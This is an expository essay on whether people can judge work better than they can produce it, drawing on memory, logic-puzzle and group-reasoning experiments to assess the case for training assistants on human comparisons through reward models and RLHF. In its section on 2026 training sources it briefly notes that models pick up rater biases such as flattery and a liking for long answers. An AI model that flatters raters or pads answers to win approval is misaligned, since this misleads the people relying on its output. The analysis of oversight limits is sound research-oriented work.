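# Judging better than one can write: the psychological evidence, and what it supports in training AI on human judgments

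## The argument for training assistants on human judgments

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. It can then continue text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example that a model at this stage, given the question "What is the capital of France?", may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy.

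People have taught such models mainly by writing good answers for them to imitate, or by comparing a model's own answers and saying which is better. Many AI developers believe that comparisons can improve a model more than written answers can, because people often recognise good work that they could not produce. That belief is mainly about people, so a good deal of the relevant evidence comes from outside computing, in experiments on memory, logic puzzles, singing, wine, poetry and student work.

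### Writing answers and comparing them

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that responds well to the request "Write a haiku about paperclips". Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, used this example in *State of GPT*, a talk at a Microsoft conference in May 2023. The obvious method is to pay someone to write the haiku. AI researchers call a human-written answer like this a demonstration. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects thousands of demonstrations for many kinds of requests and trains the model to predict them word by word, just as it earlier learned to predict internet text. Writing demonstrations can be slow. Karpathy described contractors who follow complex instructions and sometimes spend hours on their answers. The contractor assigned the paperclip request may also be unable to write a good haiku.

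The alternative is to leave the writing to the model. After a round of imitation it produces two paperclip haikus, and a person, usually known as a rater or annotator, says which is better. That statement is preference feedback. Improving a model takes far more judgments than people can supply by hand, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will choose. The reward model takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number. A common formula, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took over from older work on ranking, turns two such numbers into a prediction:

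$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the prediction depends only on the difference between them. If haiku A scores 1.5 and haiku B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters keep picking B, its score goes up. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, so the predicted chance never rises above 95%.

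The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains the language model to score well with the reward model. In the simplest version, the language model writes a batch of paperclip haikus, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring one as if it were a demonstration. Other versions adjust the language model after each attempt to make high-scoring answers a little more likely.

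*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its openly released models, describes training on both demonstrations and comparisons in unusual detail. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and then gathered about 1.4 million comparisons. For each comparison, a rater wrote a request, saw two answers from different variants of the model, chose one, and marked how strongly they preferred it. The team collected new comparisons weekly, because a reward model trained only on an older model's answers is less accurate on a newer model's. They shifted towards comparisons partly because, when they examined 180 examples by hand, they were surprised to find that answers from the model trained on demonstrations were often competitive with those people had written.

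### The argument in steps

The case for comparisons as a way past the teachers runs as follows.

1. People can tell which of two answers is better even when both are better than anything they could write.
2. A reward model can learn those judgments well enough to apply them to answers that nobody has rated.
3. A language model sometimes writes an answer better than its demonstrators', and training against the reward model makes such answers more common.
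4. A model that learns from comparisons can therefore become better than the people who wrote its demonstrations.

The first premise is the psychological claim that there is a generation–verification gap, a difference between how well someone can judge a kind of work and how well they can produce it. The claims about the reward model and optimisation belong to machine learning, and engineers can test them without knowing anything about human judgment.

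Training on human comparisons still depends on people judging better than they can write. Each time a model that writes haikus improves, raters have to compare better haikus than before, and they must still be able to tell which is better. Presumably there is a level of quality above which a rater can no longer do this. Above that level, called the judging limit, the comparisons contain no information about quality for a reward model to learn.

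The idea is older than chat assistants. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with video games and simulated robots. They wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Nobody can show such a machine how to move, but people can watch it, so raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. The backflip is strong evidence that people can teach what they cannot demonstrate, but it is also very easy to judge, because the robot either lands on its foot or falls over.

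Jan Leike, a co-author of that paper, turned the idea into a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wrote that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, from sport to smartphones to academic papers, though he granted exceptions such as forged signatures. He applied the principle to AI safety research, arguing that if people can check research they could not have done themselves, AI systems can do much of it under human supervision.

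Touvron and colleagues at Meta applied the principle to writing. They argued that a model trained by imitation can write only as well as the most skilled annotators, but that a model producing its own answers may write something even the best annotators would not have attempted, and people can still give useful feedback on it. They compared this to art, writing that few of us are accomplished artists, yet "our ability to appreciate and critique art remains intact." They did not test the argument by measuring how well the annotators wrote and how well those annotators judged, and they presented the conclusion as something they "posit".

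The same passage contains another argument that is easy to confuse with this one. The quality of annotators' work varies, and a model that imitates them learns from their bad days as well as their good ones. Comparisons help by weeding out the bad answers, but this requires only that raters recognize work worse than their own best, which hardly anyone would doubt they can do. A model could far outperform its average demonstrator this way without any rater judging above their own level. So when an assistant outperforms the people who wrote its training examples, that does not by itself show that people can judge better than they can write.

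The machine-learning premises also have weak points. When a rater had marked one answer as significantly better, Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the rater's choice 80.7% of the time. When the rater saw a negligible difference or was unsure, agreement fell to 54.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement over all pairs was 63.2%. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear-cut pairs matter most for improving the model, which is plausible early on, when bad answers are common. If the answers improve and become closer in quality, more pairs will be hard to judge. Optimisation can also damage abilities that nobody is monitoring. The third RLHF version of Meta's model was worse than earlier versions at rhyming lines in poems, and the team corrected this by also training on the best answers from all of them.

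### Four meanings of "easier"

People who say that judging is easier than writing can have at least four different advantages in mind, and some support the argument better than others.

Judging is easier than writing partly because it demands less of memory. Someone writing a haiku about paperclips has to think of the word "clasp", while a judge reads it on the page and only has to see that it fits. This advantage is limited to what the judge has already learned. For example, a rater who never knew the correct dose of a drug will not recognise it in an assistant's answer.

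Judges also do less searching. A writer must find a good haiku among the immense number that seventeen syllables allow, while a judge has only two to compare. Leike cites a strict version of this from computer science, the class of problems where anyone can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Fixed rules determine whether a solution to one of those problems is correct, but the rules of haiku determine little beyond the syllable count, so the judge must supply the standard.

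Judging can also spare people the motor or craft skill that producing something requires, as it did in the robot experiments and as the comparison with art suggests. Writing a haiku takes no difficult finger movements, but it does take practised control of sound and line. Whether people develop an ear for that control more easily than they learn to exercise it is a question for experiment.

Finally, judging saves time. Leike estimates that writing a paper for a leading machine-learning conference takes more than a thousand hours, and that four reviews of it take about twelve. For a developer with a budget, this may be the most valuable saving, since the same money buys many more judgments than demonstrations. But it is little evidence that people judge better than they write. A contractor who could write an excellent haiku in an afternoon, and can recognise one in ten seconds, is faster at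 judging but no better at it. Training on her comparisons could lead a model to write better haiku than she writes to a deadline, but nothing in the example suggests that the model could surpass her best work.

Each of the psychological cases below tests one or more of the ways that judging can be easier than producing. A gap between the two abilities in one of these respects is weak evidence for a gap in another. For example, if someone recognises a face they could not have described, that tells us about their memory but not about whether they could referee a proof.

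### Agreement and correctness

Testing any of this means measuring how good a judge is, in both reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a rater's judgments agree with each other, or with other raters' judgments. We can test it by checking whether someone shown the same two haikus a week apart makes the same choice, or whether ten people choose the same one. Validity is how far the judgments track the quality that matters, measured by something other than the raters. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is reliable but not valid.

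Low reliability limits validity, because a rater whose choices are mostly random cannot track quality closely. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. If ten raters all prefer the longer of two answers because length looks like effort, they will agree with one another, and adding ninety raters with the same preference will not make the judgments more valid. Averaging more judgments tends to cancel out raters' independent errors, but it does not remove a bias they share.

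Most of the figures that AI developers publish measure agreement. Leike reported that the people who compared answers for OpenAI agreed with each other around 70 to 80% of the time. Meta's 63.2% is the rate at which a reward model predicted a rater's choice, and it doesn't measure whether the rater chose well. Christiano and colleagues could measure the effect of human error because they used video games, which have scores. They trained one system on human comparisons and another on artificial comparisons that followed the score exactly. In most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of artificial ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer artificial ones. In one game, *Q\*bert*, the system that learned from people never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to watch.

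Most tasks people give an assistant, such as writing a haiku, have no objective score. Karpathy made this point in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*, he described the reward model as a copy of the raters' "vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people. He asked readers to imagine training a program to play the board game Go on perhaps 100,000 human opinions about which position looked better, and expected the opinions to mislead it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplayed the best human players, had learned from winning and losing. His haiku and Go examples are compatible, but the haiku example concerns whether raters can judge at all, while the Go example concerns whether their judgments are valid at a level of play above their own.

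### Where the judgments come from in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training signal. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use automatic checks. A program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and the model learns from the result. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was trained first on a large scale with checkable problems, with a reward model for general preferences added only at the end. Where automatic checks work, nobody has to judge the answer, so the argument no longer depends on people judging better than they can write.

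A program can count the syllables in a haiku but cannot judge whether the haiku is good. For requests like that, developers often use another AI model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria specific to the request. An AI model has usually drafted the rubric too. Price is a large part of the appeal, since Lambert estimates that a single comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI model. AI models now write demonstrations as well. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 models on about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other AI models, so a model can now be better than its demonstrators without being better than people.

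Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisier than AI judgments but less biased. In the terms above, AI judges are more reliable but may be less valid. Lambert also lists biases that models pick up from human preference data, including a liking for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery. He reports that companies still regard human comparisons as a substantial competitive advantage, and that the proportions of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models are not public.

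## Recognising in memory tests what cannot be recalled

Psychologists have used memory tests to compare recognising with producing since at least the 1920s. They show people a list of words and later test them in one of two ways. In a free-recall test, people write down every word they can remember, in any order and without hints. In a recognition test, they see a word from the list beside a new one and say which was on the list, or they see words one at a time and say whether each was on it.

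In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), the psychologist Lionel Standing tested recall and recognition in the same people. Ten students saw 200 common English words for five seconds each, then spent 40 minutes writing down as many as they could. They recalled 24.5 words on average. They then chose 40 times between a word they had seen and a new one, and were correct about 84% of the time.

The two scores can't be compared directly, because a person who remembers nothing still gets about half the two-choice questions right by guessing. Standing assumed that each wrong choice was an unlucky guess matched by a lucky one, so he subtracted twice the number of errors from the number of questions. The students made 6.55 errors in 40 questions, which implies 13.1 guesses and 26.9 words remembered. For the whole list of 200, that is about 134 words, more than five times as many as the students could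 write down. Another group, tested on 200 photographs, could describe about 52 from memory and recognised an estimated 175.

Recognition also stays accurate for much longer lists. Standing describes an earlier experiment in which Roger Shepard (1967) showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each. They were right 98% of the time when they chose between an old picture and a new one immediately afterwards. In similar tests, scores were 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences.

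Standing then showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days. They answered 83% of 160 two-choice questions correctly on average. With the same correction for guessing, they had retained about 6,600 pictures. That number is an extrapolation from five people and 160 questions, but it fits the results for shorter lists, where each tenfold increase in the number of photographs multiplied the number retained by about eight and a half.

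### Searching and checking

In the early 1970s Walter Kintsch, and separately John Anderson and Gordon Bower, explained the difference by dividing recall into two stages. Suppose the list contained the word "cotton". Someone trying to recall it first has to think of it, perhaps by going from "clothes" to "shirt" to "cotton". They then check whether it was on the list, and write it down if they think it was. A recognition test supplies the word, so only the check remains. In a recall test, someone who never thinks of "cotton" is scored as having forgotten it, even if they would have recognised it.

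When experimenters arrange a list into a hierarchy of categories, people recall two to three times as many words as when the order is random, but the arrangement helps less in recognition tests. The generate-then-recognise account can explain this, as well as the overall difference in scores, if categories mainly help people search their memory.

A rater comparing two haikus about paperclips is in a similar position to someone taking a recognition test. Recall involves searching for an answer and then checking it, and in RLHF a machine does the searching while a person does the checking.

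The division works well only if the search turns up good candidates reasonably often. In a two-choice test, half the words on show are correct. Imagine instead that one of Standing's students tried to reconstruct the list by reading through the dictionary of 25,000 words from which he drew it. If she accepted 67% of the 200 old words and mistakenly accepted 5% of the 24,800 new ones, she would end up with 134 correct words and 1,240 wrong ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a study of language models, give the general formula:

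$$\text{share of accepted candidates that are correct} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here b is the proportion of candidates that are correct, h is the proportion of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and f is the proportion of wrong candidates that she accepts. For the dictionary reader the result is about 10%. If half the candidates were correct, the same judge would be right about 93% of the time when she accepted one. So a judge's score on a balanced test may be a poor guide to how useful she would be in a search where nearly every candidate is wrong.

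### Recalling a word after failing to recognise it

If recall always includes a check, people should not be able to recall a word that they fail to recognise. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson tested this in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973) and found that people often recalled words they had failed to recognise.

Their students first studied 24 target words, each printed beside a weakly related cue, such as "ground" beside COLD. The experimenters then gave them a word strongly related to each target, such as "hot", and asked them to write down whatever words it brought to mind. The students produced about 18 of the 24 targets this way. Next they circled any of their answers that they remembered from the list, but they circled only 24% of the targets they had written. When the experimenters gave them back the original cues, they recalled 63% of the targets.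 Many had written a word from the list, looked at it without recognising it, and then recalled it a few minutes later.

Encoding specificity, a principle Thomson and Tulving had proposed in 1970, explains this. What helps someone retrieve a memory depends on how they understood the item when they stored it. In their earlier experiments, weak cues seen during study helped recall a great deal, while strongly associated words not seen during study did not help. A student who studied "ground COLD" presumably stored something like the feel of cold earth, and "cold" as the opposite of "hot" was a poor match for it. Ozubko (2021) gives the example of someone who studies GENERAL beside "military", pictures an army officer, and fails to recognise the word when it appears beside "specific". The size of the effect depends on such shifts in meaning. Students who studied WEAK beside "brave" recognised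 it well after "strong" had brought it to mind, because the word kept the same sense.

The result disproves the simplest form of the generate-then-recognise account, in which recognition is just recall without the search. The checking step can also fail, depending on the setting. But the students recalled so much because they had the original cues. Tulving had already reported cued recall that was higher than recognition in *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968), where he wrote that recall without cues would certainly have been lower. Writing from a blank page is more like recall without cues, so the usual advantage of recognition still holds there.

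Raters could well fail in the way Tulving and Thomson's students did. A nurse may know that two drugs interact dangerously, and would say so if asked, yet miss the problem when an AI assistant's long treatment plan mentions one drug at the start and the other near the end. Nothing in the plan prompts her to use what she knows.

### How the wrong alternatives affect the score

Recognition scores also depend on the wrong answers on offer. If a person remembers a proportion p of the items and guesses blindly among k options for the rest, the expected score is

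$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

Someone who remembers 67% of a list and guesses the rest scores about 84% with two options and 75% with four. Standing tested whether adding options affects anything besides the odds of a lucky guess. Four people studied 100 items at a time, then tried to pick out an old item from among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. After correcting for guessing, he estimated that they remembered about 90 pictures and 67 words on average, and the estimates did not fall steadily as he added options.

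He chose those wrong options at random, however, and a misleading option causes many more errors than an irrelevant one. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had students study lists such as "bed, rest, awake", whose words were all related to one missing word, in this case "sleep". The students wrote down the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. In recognition tests they claimed to have seen it about as often as words they had studied, often with high confidence. This is a shared bias, because the list makes everyone prone to the same mistake.

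A teacher can therefore make the same class look knowledgeable or ignorant by changing the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. Few people would pick "Banana" as the capital of France, but a few would pick "London", and perhaps more would pick "Lyon". Comparing two assistant answers is also harder when the worse one is plausible, which is likely when both come from the same model or closely related ones. A rater who is good at rejecting obvious nonsense may then do little better than chance.

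### Judging work with no original to match

In these experiments, people correctly recognised only things they had already seen. The 2008 review *Familiarity Breeds Attempts* distinguishes between knowing that one has encountered an object before and knowing what it was. A person can know both without knowing whether the object is good. Standing's students could say which of two photographs he had shown them, and could have done so just as well if both had been badly composed.

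A rater reading a new essay has no original in memory to compare it with. She has to judge it by a standard, such as an idea of what makes an argument coherent, and memory experiments cannot show whether people hold standards that their own writing fails to meet. Recognising that unfamiliar reasoning is correct is a separate ability, which psychologists have studied with logic puzzles.

Raters are still spared the search of memory that recall requires, and much of what they do while reading is ordinary recognition. They notice a wrong date, for example, or a phrase they have read too many times. A model trained on such judgments could include more of what its raters know than any of them would remember while writing, and in that sense could write better than they do. But where a rater's knowledge runs out, familiarity may even mislead her into trusting an answer because it resembles things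 she has read before.

### The same gap in language models

Language models also recognise facts that they cannot produce, and researchers can control exactly what a model is trained on. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight openly available models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. As training went on, they asked each model what the cure was, whether it was Hoibalbali, and whether it was some other, incorrect treatment.

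All eight models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could reliably give the answer. At some points in training, a model could verify facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. The gap between the two abilities shrank with more training, though it never closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

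After training on sentences that gave a new answer to a question, the models gave that answer when asked. But when verifying answers, they still accepted the old one as correct too, so their verification would not help someone choose between the two.

Commercial models behaved similarly on real facts. Asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, a model checking both claims would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. The choice of wrong answers mattered here too. When checking which song held a given place in the American charts, models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place in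 a neighbouring week.

Searching memory is only part of the difficulty of producing an answer. Chen and colleagues showed models a list of 15 words and asked them either to judge single words, for instance on whether they contained a double letter, or to write out all the words that qualified. Every candidate was in view, so the models did not have to search their memory. Chen and colleagues scored both tasks from 0 to 1, deducting marks for wrong inclusions and omissions. From the smallest to the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, judging improved from 0.60 to 0.77 and listing from 0.26 to 0.48. These models had to answer immediately. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between its judging and listing scores on this kind of task shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, so its gap came mostly from having to answer without reasoning.

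Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers use the term generation–verification gap for several different things, and they distinguish three. The factual gap is the difference between recalling something, such as a name, and recognising it in a list. The computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding it. They call finding a solution "provably harder" for many problems, but for the best-known class of these, computer scientists widely believe this and have not proved it. The aesthetic gap is the ability to see that writing or art is excellent without being able to make anything like it.

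A request to an assistant can involve all three. Checking a date in an essay is factual, checking a calculation in it is computational, and deciding whether it is well written is aesthetic. Their evidence is weakest for the aesthetic gap. They chose to study facts partly because researchers can measure success objectively, which they say is not possible for aesthetic work. For the aesthetic gap in people, they offer only examples, the Sistine Chapel and Shakespeare's prose. Most people hear that these are masterpieces long before they form their own opinion, so their admiration could come partly from memory.

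## Accepting solutions to logic puzzles that one could not find

The right answer to a logic puzzle follows from rules that everybody accepts, so experimenters know who judged correctly. The people judging have usually never seen the solution before, so they cannot recognize it as they would an item in a memory test. If people who cannot solve a puzzle accept the right solution when shown it, and reject wrong ones, they can judge reasoning that they could not have produced.

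### The four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle that researchers have since used in dozens of studies. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. An experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the claim?

Most people choose A and 4, or just A. The right answer is A and 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K and the 4 cannot break the rule whatever is on their backs, because K is a consonant and 4 is even.

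Of the first 128 students Wason tested, five solved the puzzle. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, report that 46% chose the cards A and 4 and another 33% chose only A. Usually about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone. One explanation is that people look for cards that could confirm the rule and neglect those that could only refute it.

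People do much better when the rule concerns something familiar. Bruckmaier and colleagues give the example "If I am standing on the Tower Bridge, I must be in London." People easily see that someone outside London is not on the bridge, and the same reasoning shows why the 7 must be turned over. So most people who fail with letters and numbers can already do the reasoning needed to follow a correct explanation.

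Explaining the logic did not always help. When Wason tried to convince participants that they had made a mistake, they resisted. Some turned over the 7 at his request and found an A, which broke the rule, but still claimed that they had not needed to choose that card.

### Groups in which one solver is enough

People solve the puzzle far more often when they can discuss it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) summarises the main comparisons. In Moshman and Geil's (1998) experiment, about 9% of people working alone found the answer, compared with about 70% of those who discussed it in small groups. The gains were smaller in later experiments, from 9% to 50% in a 2007 study and from 20% to 63% in a Japanese one.

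In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the puzzle. Every sample underestimated how much better groups would do, and people did so even after working on the puzzle in a group themselves.

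Researchers call the usual pattern in such groups "truth wins". If one member has the right answer, the group adopts it, even when everyone else began with the same wrong one. Suppose each person has a probability p of solving the puzzle alone, and a solver always persuades the others. The share of groups of n people that end up with the right answer is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If p is 20%, groups of five would be right 67% of the time, close to the Japanese result. If p is 10%, they would be right only 41% of the time, and a group would need about twelve members to reach 70%. Moshman and Geil's groups were smaller, so some probably worked out the answer together even though no member had found it alone. Group results therefore overstate how well people judge, because group members also help produce the answer, while a rater comparing two finished replies does not.

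### Four conditions for truth to win

In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis, two psychologists who studied group problem-solving, set out what has to be in place before a member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the rest:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic or logic, within which the problem can be solved.
2. There is enough information to solve the problem within that system.
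3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough about the system to recognise a correct solution when someone else proposes it.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is correct.

The case for training on comparisons requires raters to recognise solutions they could not find. Laughlin and Ellis treated this ability as one that depends on what people already know and that a group may lack.

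Laughlin also placed tasks on a scale according to how far anyone can demonstrate an answer. Logic and mathematics are at one end, and matters of taste or opinion, such as whether a haiku is good, are at the other. According to *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025), the usual model for matters of taste or opinion is that a group adopts the view that two-thirds of its members already hold. Under that model, one person with better taste than the others would normally be overruled.

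### Reading a single argument

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested how well people judge a finished argument without discussion. They gave 42 students in Paris three short arithmetic problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

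After each answer, a student read a printed argument by an earlier participant, either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one. The researchers matched the arguments for length and chose ones without phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", so that readers could not tell how sure the writer had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one did not switch in any of 35 cases.

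The next experiment gave a harder puzzle to 215 people recruited online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

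Only 19 people gave the correct answer, "yes", with a valid reason, while 166 gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. Of those 166, 65 (39%) switched after reading one argument for "yes", and 62 of the 65 could then explain the answer correctly. None of the 19 switched the other way. People who had been more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to give it up.

Trouche and colleagues also checked whether readers were following the logic or were just attracted by the wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct, and kept the old argument for "yes". Of the 26 people who had answered correctly, one was persuaded by the argument.

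These results are good evidence that some people can follow reasoning they could not produce, but weaker evidence that they reject bad reasoning. In the original puzzles, everyone who resisted the wrong argument had already solved the problem. In the altered version, the right answer was also the one that comes to mind first, so the wrong argument was easier to resist. Most people who failed a puzzle had accepted the bad argument before the experimenters showed them anything, and in each of these tests more than half stuck with it.

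One version of the Linda experiment closely resembles a rater's task, because everyone read an argument for each answer. Of the 55 people whose answers the researchers analysed, five had solved the puzzle alone, and 26 gave the right answer after reading both arguments. That is five times as many, but a pairwise accuracy of only 47%, no better than tossing a coin. A reward model trained on those 55 choices would score the wrong answer slightly higher than the right one. More choices from similar people would not help, because nearly all the errors were the same. A large generation–verification gap can therefore exist among judges whose comparisons would be useless for training. The sample was small, though, and a rater who had not already chosen an answer might do better.

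### Seeing an answer without the reasons

Raters sometimes see a conclusion with little reasoning behind it. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, compared hearing other people's reasons with seeing only their answers. They divided 226 first-year students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students worked alone on the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles for about five minutes, writing down an answer every minute. Students in six groups then discussed the puzzles with their neighbours. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answer sheets but not talk.

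During discussion, the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) multiplied by about two and a half every minute on both puzzles. In the silent groups, the odds did not rise on the Linda puzzle. On the bat-and-ball puzzle they rose by about 16% a minute, more slowly than when the same students had worked alone. Discussion could spread the right answer even when very few people had it at the start, two out of 14 in one group and three out of 24 in another. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start or at the end.

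The silent groups' failure on the bat-and-ball puzzle is surprising, since the answer is so easy to check. A student who saw "5 cents" on a neighbour's sheet only had to add it to $1.05, but apparently few did. People do not always check an answer when they can, and these students seem to have needed someone to give them a reason.

Knowing what most people thought made no difference either. Claidière and colleagues told some online participants that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer to the Linda puzzle, and nobody who had started with the usual wrong answer switched. When participants also saw an argument for each answer, 62% of those who had started out wrong switched if the majority favoured the right answer and 47% if it favoured the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. Including those who were right from the start, probably somewhat more than half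 of the participants ended up with the right answer, slightly more than in the earlier test with both arguments.

Authority did have an effect. When the experimenters announced the correct answer without an argument, 39% of people who had been wrong accepted it, and when they added an argument, 78% did. Of the 22 people who accepted the bare announcement, only seven could give a complete and correct reason, so the other 15 had adopted a correct belief without understanding it. The experimenters did not try announcing a wrong answer, but people who accept an answer without understanding it have little protection against a false one.

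How well the right answer is explained also affects whether people accept it. A fragment of an argument, such as the remark that the answer would be true whatever Linda's marital status, persuaded 22% of those who had been wrong, while a complete argument persuaded 50%. A rater may likewise pass over a correct reply because its explanation is too brief to follow.

### Why people might judge arguments better than they make them

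Reading an explanation takes less work than finding one, which may be enough to account for these results. Hugo Mercier, a psychologist who worked on the experiments above, thinks there is another reason. In *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016), he argues that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and decide whether to be persuaded. People producing arguments look for reasons that support their own side and don't examine them very carefully, because the other person in a conversation will object to weak ones. They judge other people's arguments more carefully, because accepting a bad one could harm them, but they also need to be open to good arguments to gain anything from listening.

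If Mercier is right, raters have another advantage over writers besides having to search less. A contractor writing a demonstration may stop at the first justification that seems adequate and miss a weakness that they would notice at once in a model's answer. This advantage depends only on people being stricter with others' arguments than with their own, not on the evolutionary part of the theory.

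Mercier also sets out when the advantage should disappear. People examine an argument most carefully when it conflicts with what they believe. If they already agree with the conclusion, they accept weak arguments, and a group that already agrees may become more extreme. People who disagree strongly and have nobody to answer their objections may reject a moderately good argument and become more convinced that they are right. A rater is often in one of these positions. She may agree with both replies or have no view on the subject, and in the simplest comparisons she reads two finished texts with nobody to question.

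Discussion also helps less when it is harder to show that an answer is correct. In the studies Mercier compares, groups did up to about three times as well as individuals on logical and mathematical puzzles, but at most about a third better at detecting lies, forecasting events, diagnosing illnesses and deciding legal cases.

### Groups that adopt a confident wrong answer

Even when the correct answer to a problem can be demonstrated, groups sometimes settle on a wrong one. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. In 24 pairs the more confident partner was right, and all 24 adopted that partner's answer. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

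Trouche and colleagues found something similar with groups of French ten-year-olds. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. How much has he made? He sells the stamp twice, each time for €10 more than he paid, so he has made €20. Many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €80 after selling it for €70 looks like a loss. When at least one child in a group had the right answer, the group adopted it in 14 of 15 cases on two other problems, but in only 8 of 13 on the stamp problem, where confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

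The children who were right about the stamp had added and subtracted correctly. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could not explain why it was wrong to count the repurchase as a loss, and so could not answer a confident classmate who had done so. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, they had the solution but could not demonstrate it. A model's reply can have the same defect if its calculation is correct but it does not explain why the more obvious answer is wrong.

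In another study, by Levin and Druyan (1993), confident children persuaded their classmates of a wrong answer to a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from speed of rotation. Trouche and colleagues point out that 13-year-olds had presumably never met that distinction, and that the wrong answer may have been the more sensible one given the physics they knew. The children's ability to judge the answers seems to have been limited by their knowledge. When judges lack the concepts a problem requires, better arguments can favour the wrong answer, and a careful judge may be misled as easily as a careless one.

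Shared beliefs can have the same effect on adults. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, about half of them in groups of three to five, whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals overall, but they did worse when a conclusion was believable and did not follow. One such argument had the premises that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman. On arguments of this kind, individuals were right 61% of the time and groups about 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. When everyone in a group finds a conclusion plausible, nobody has much reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

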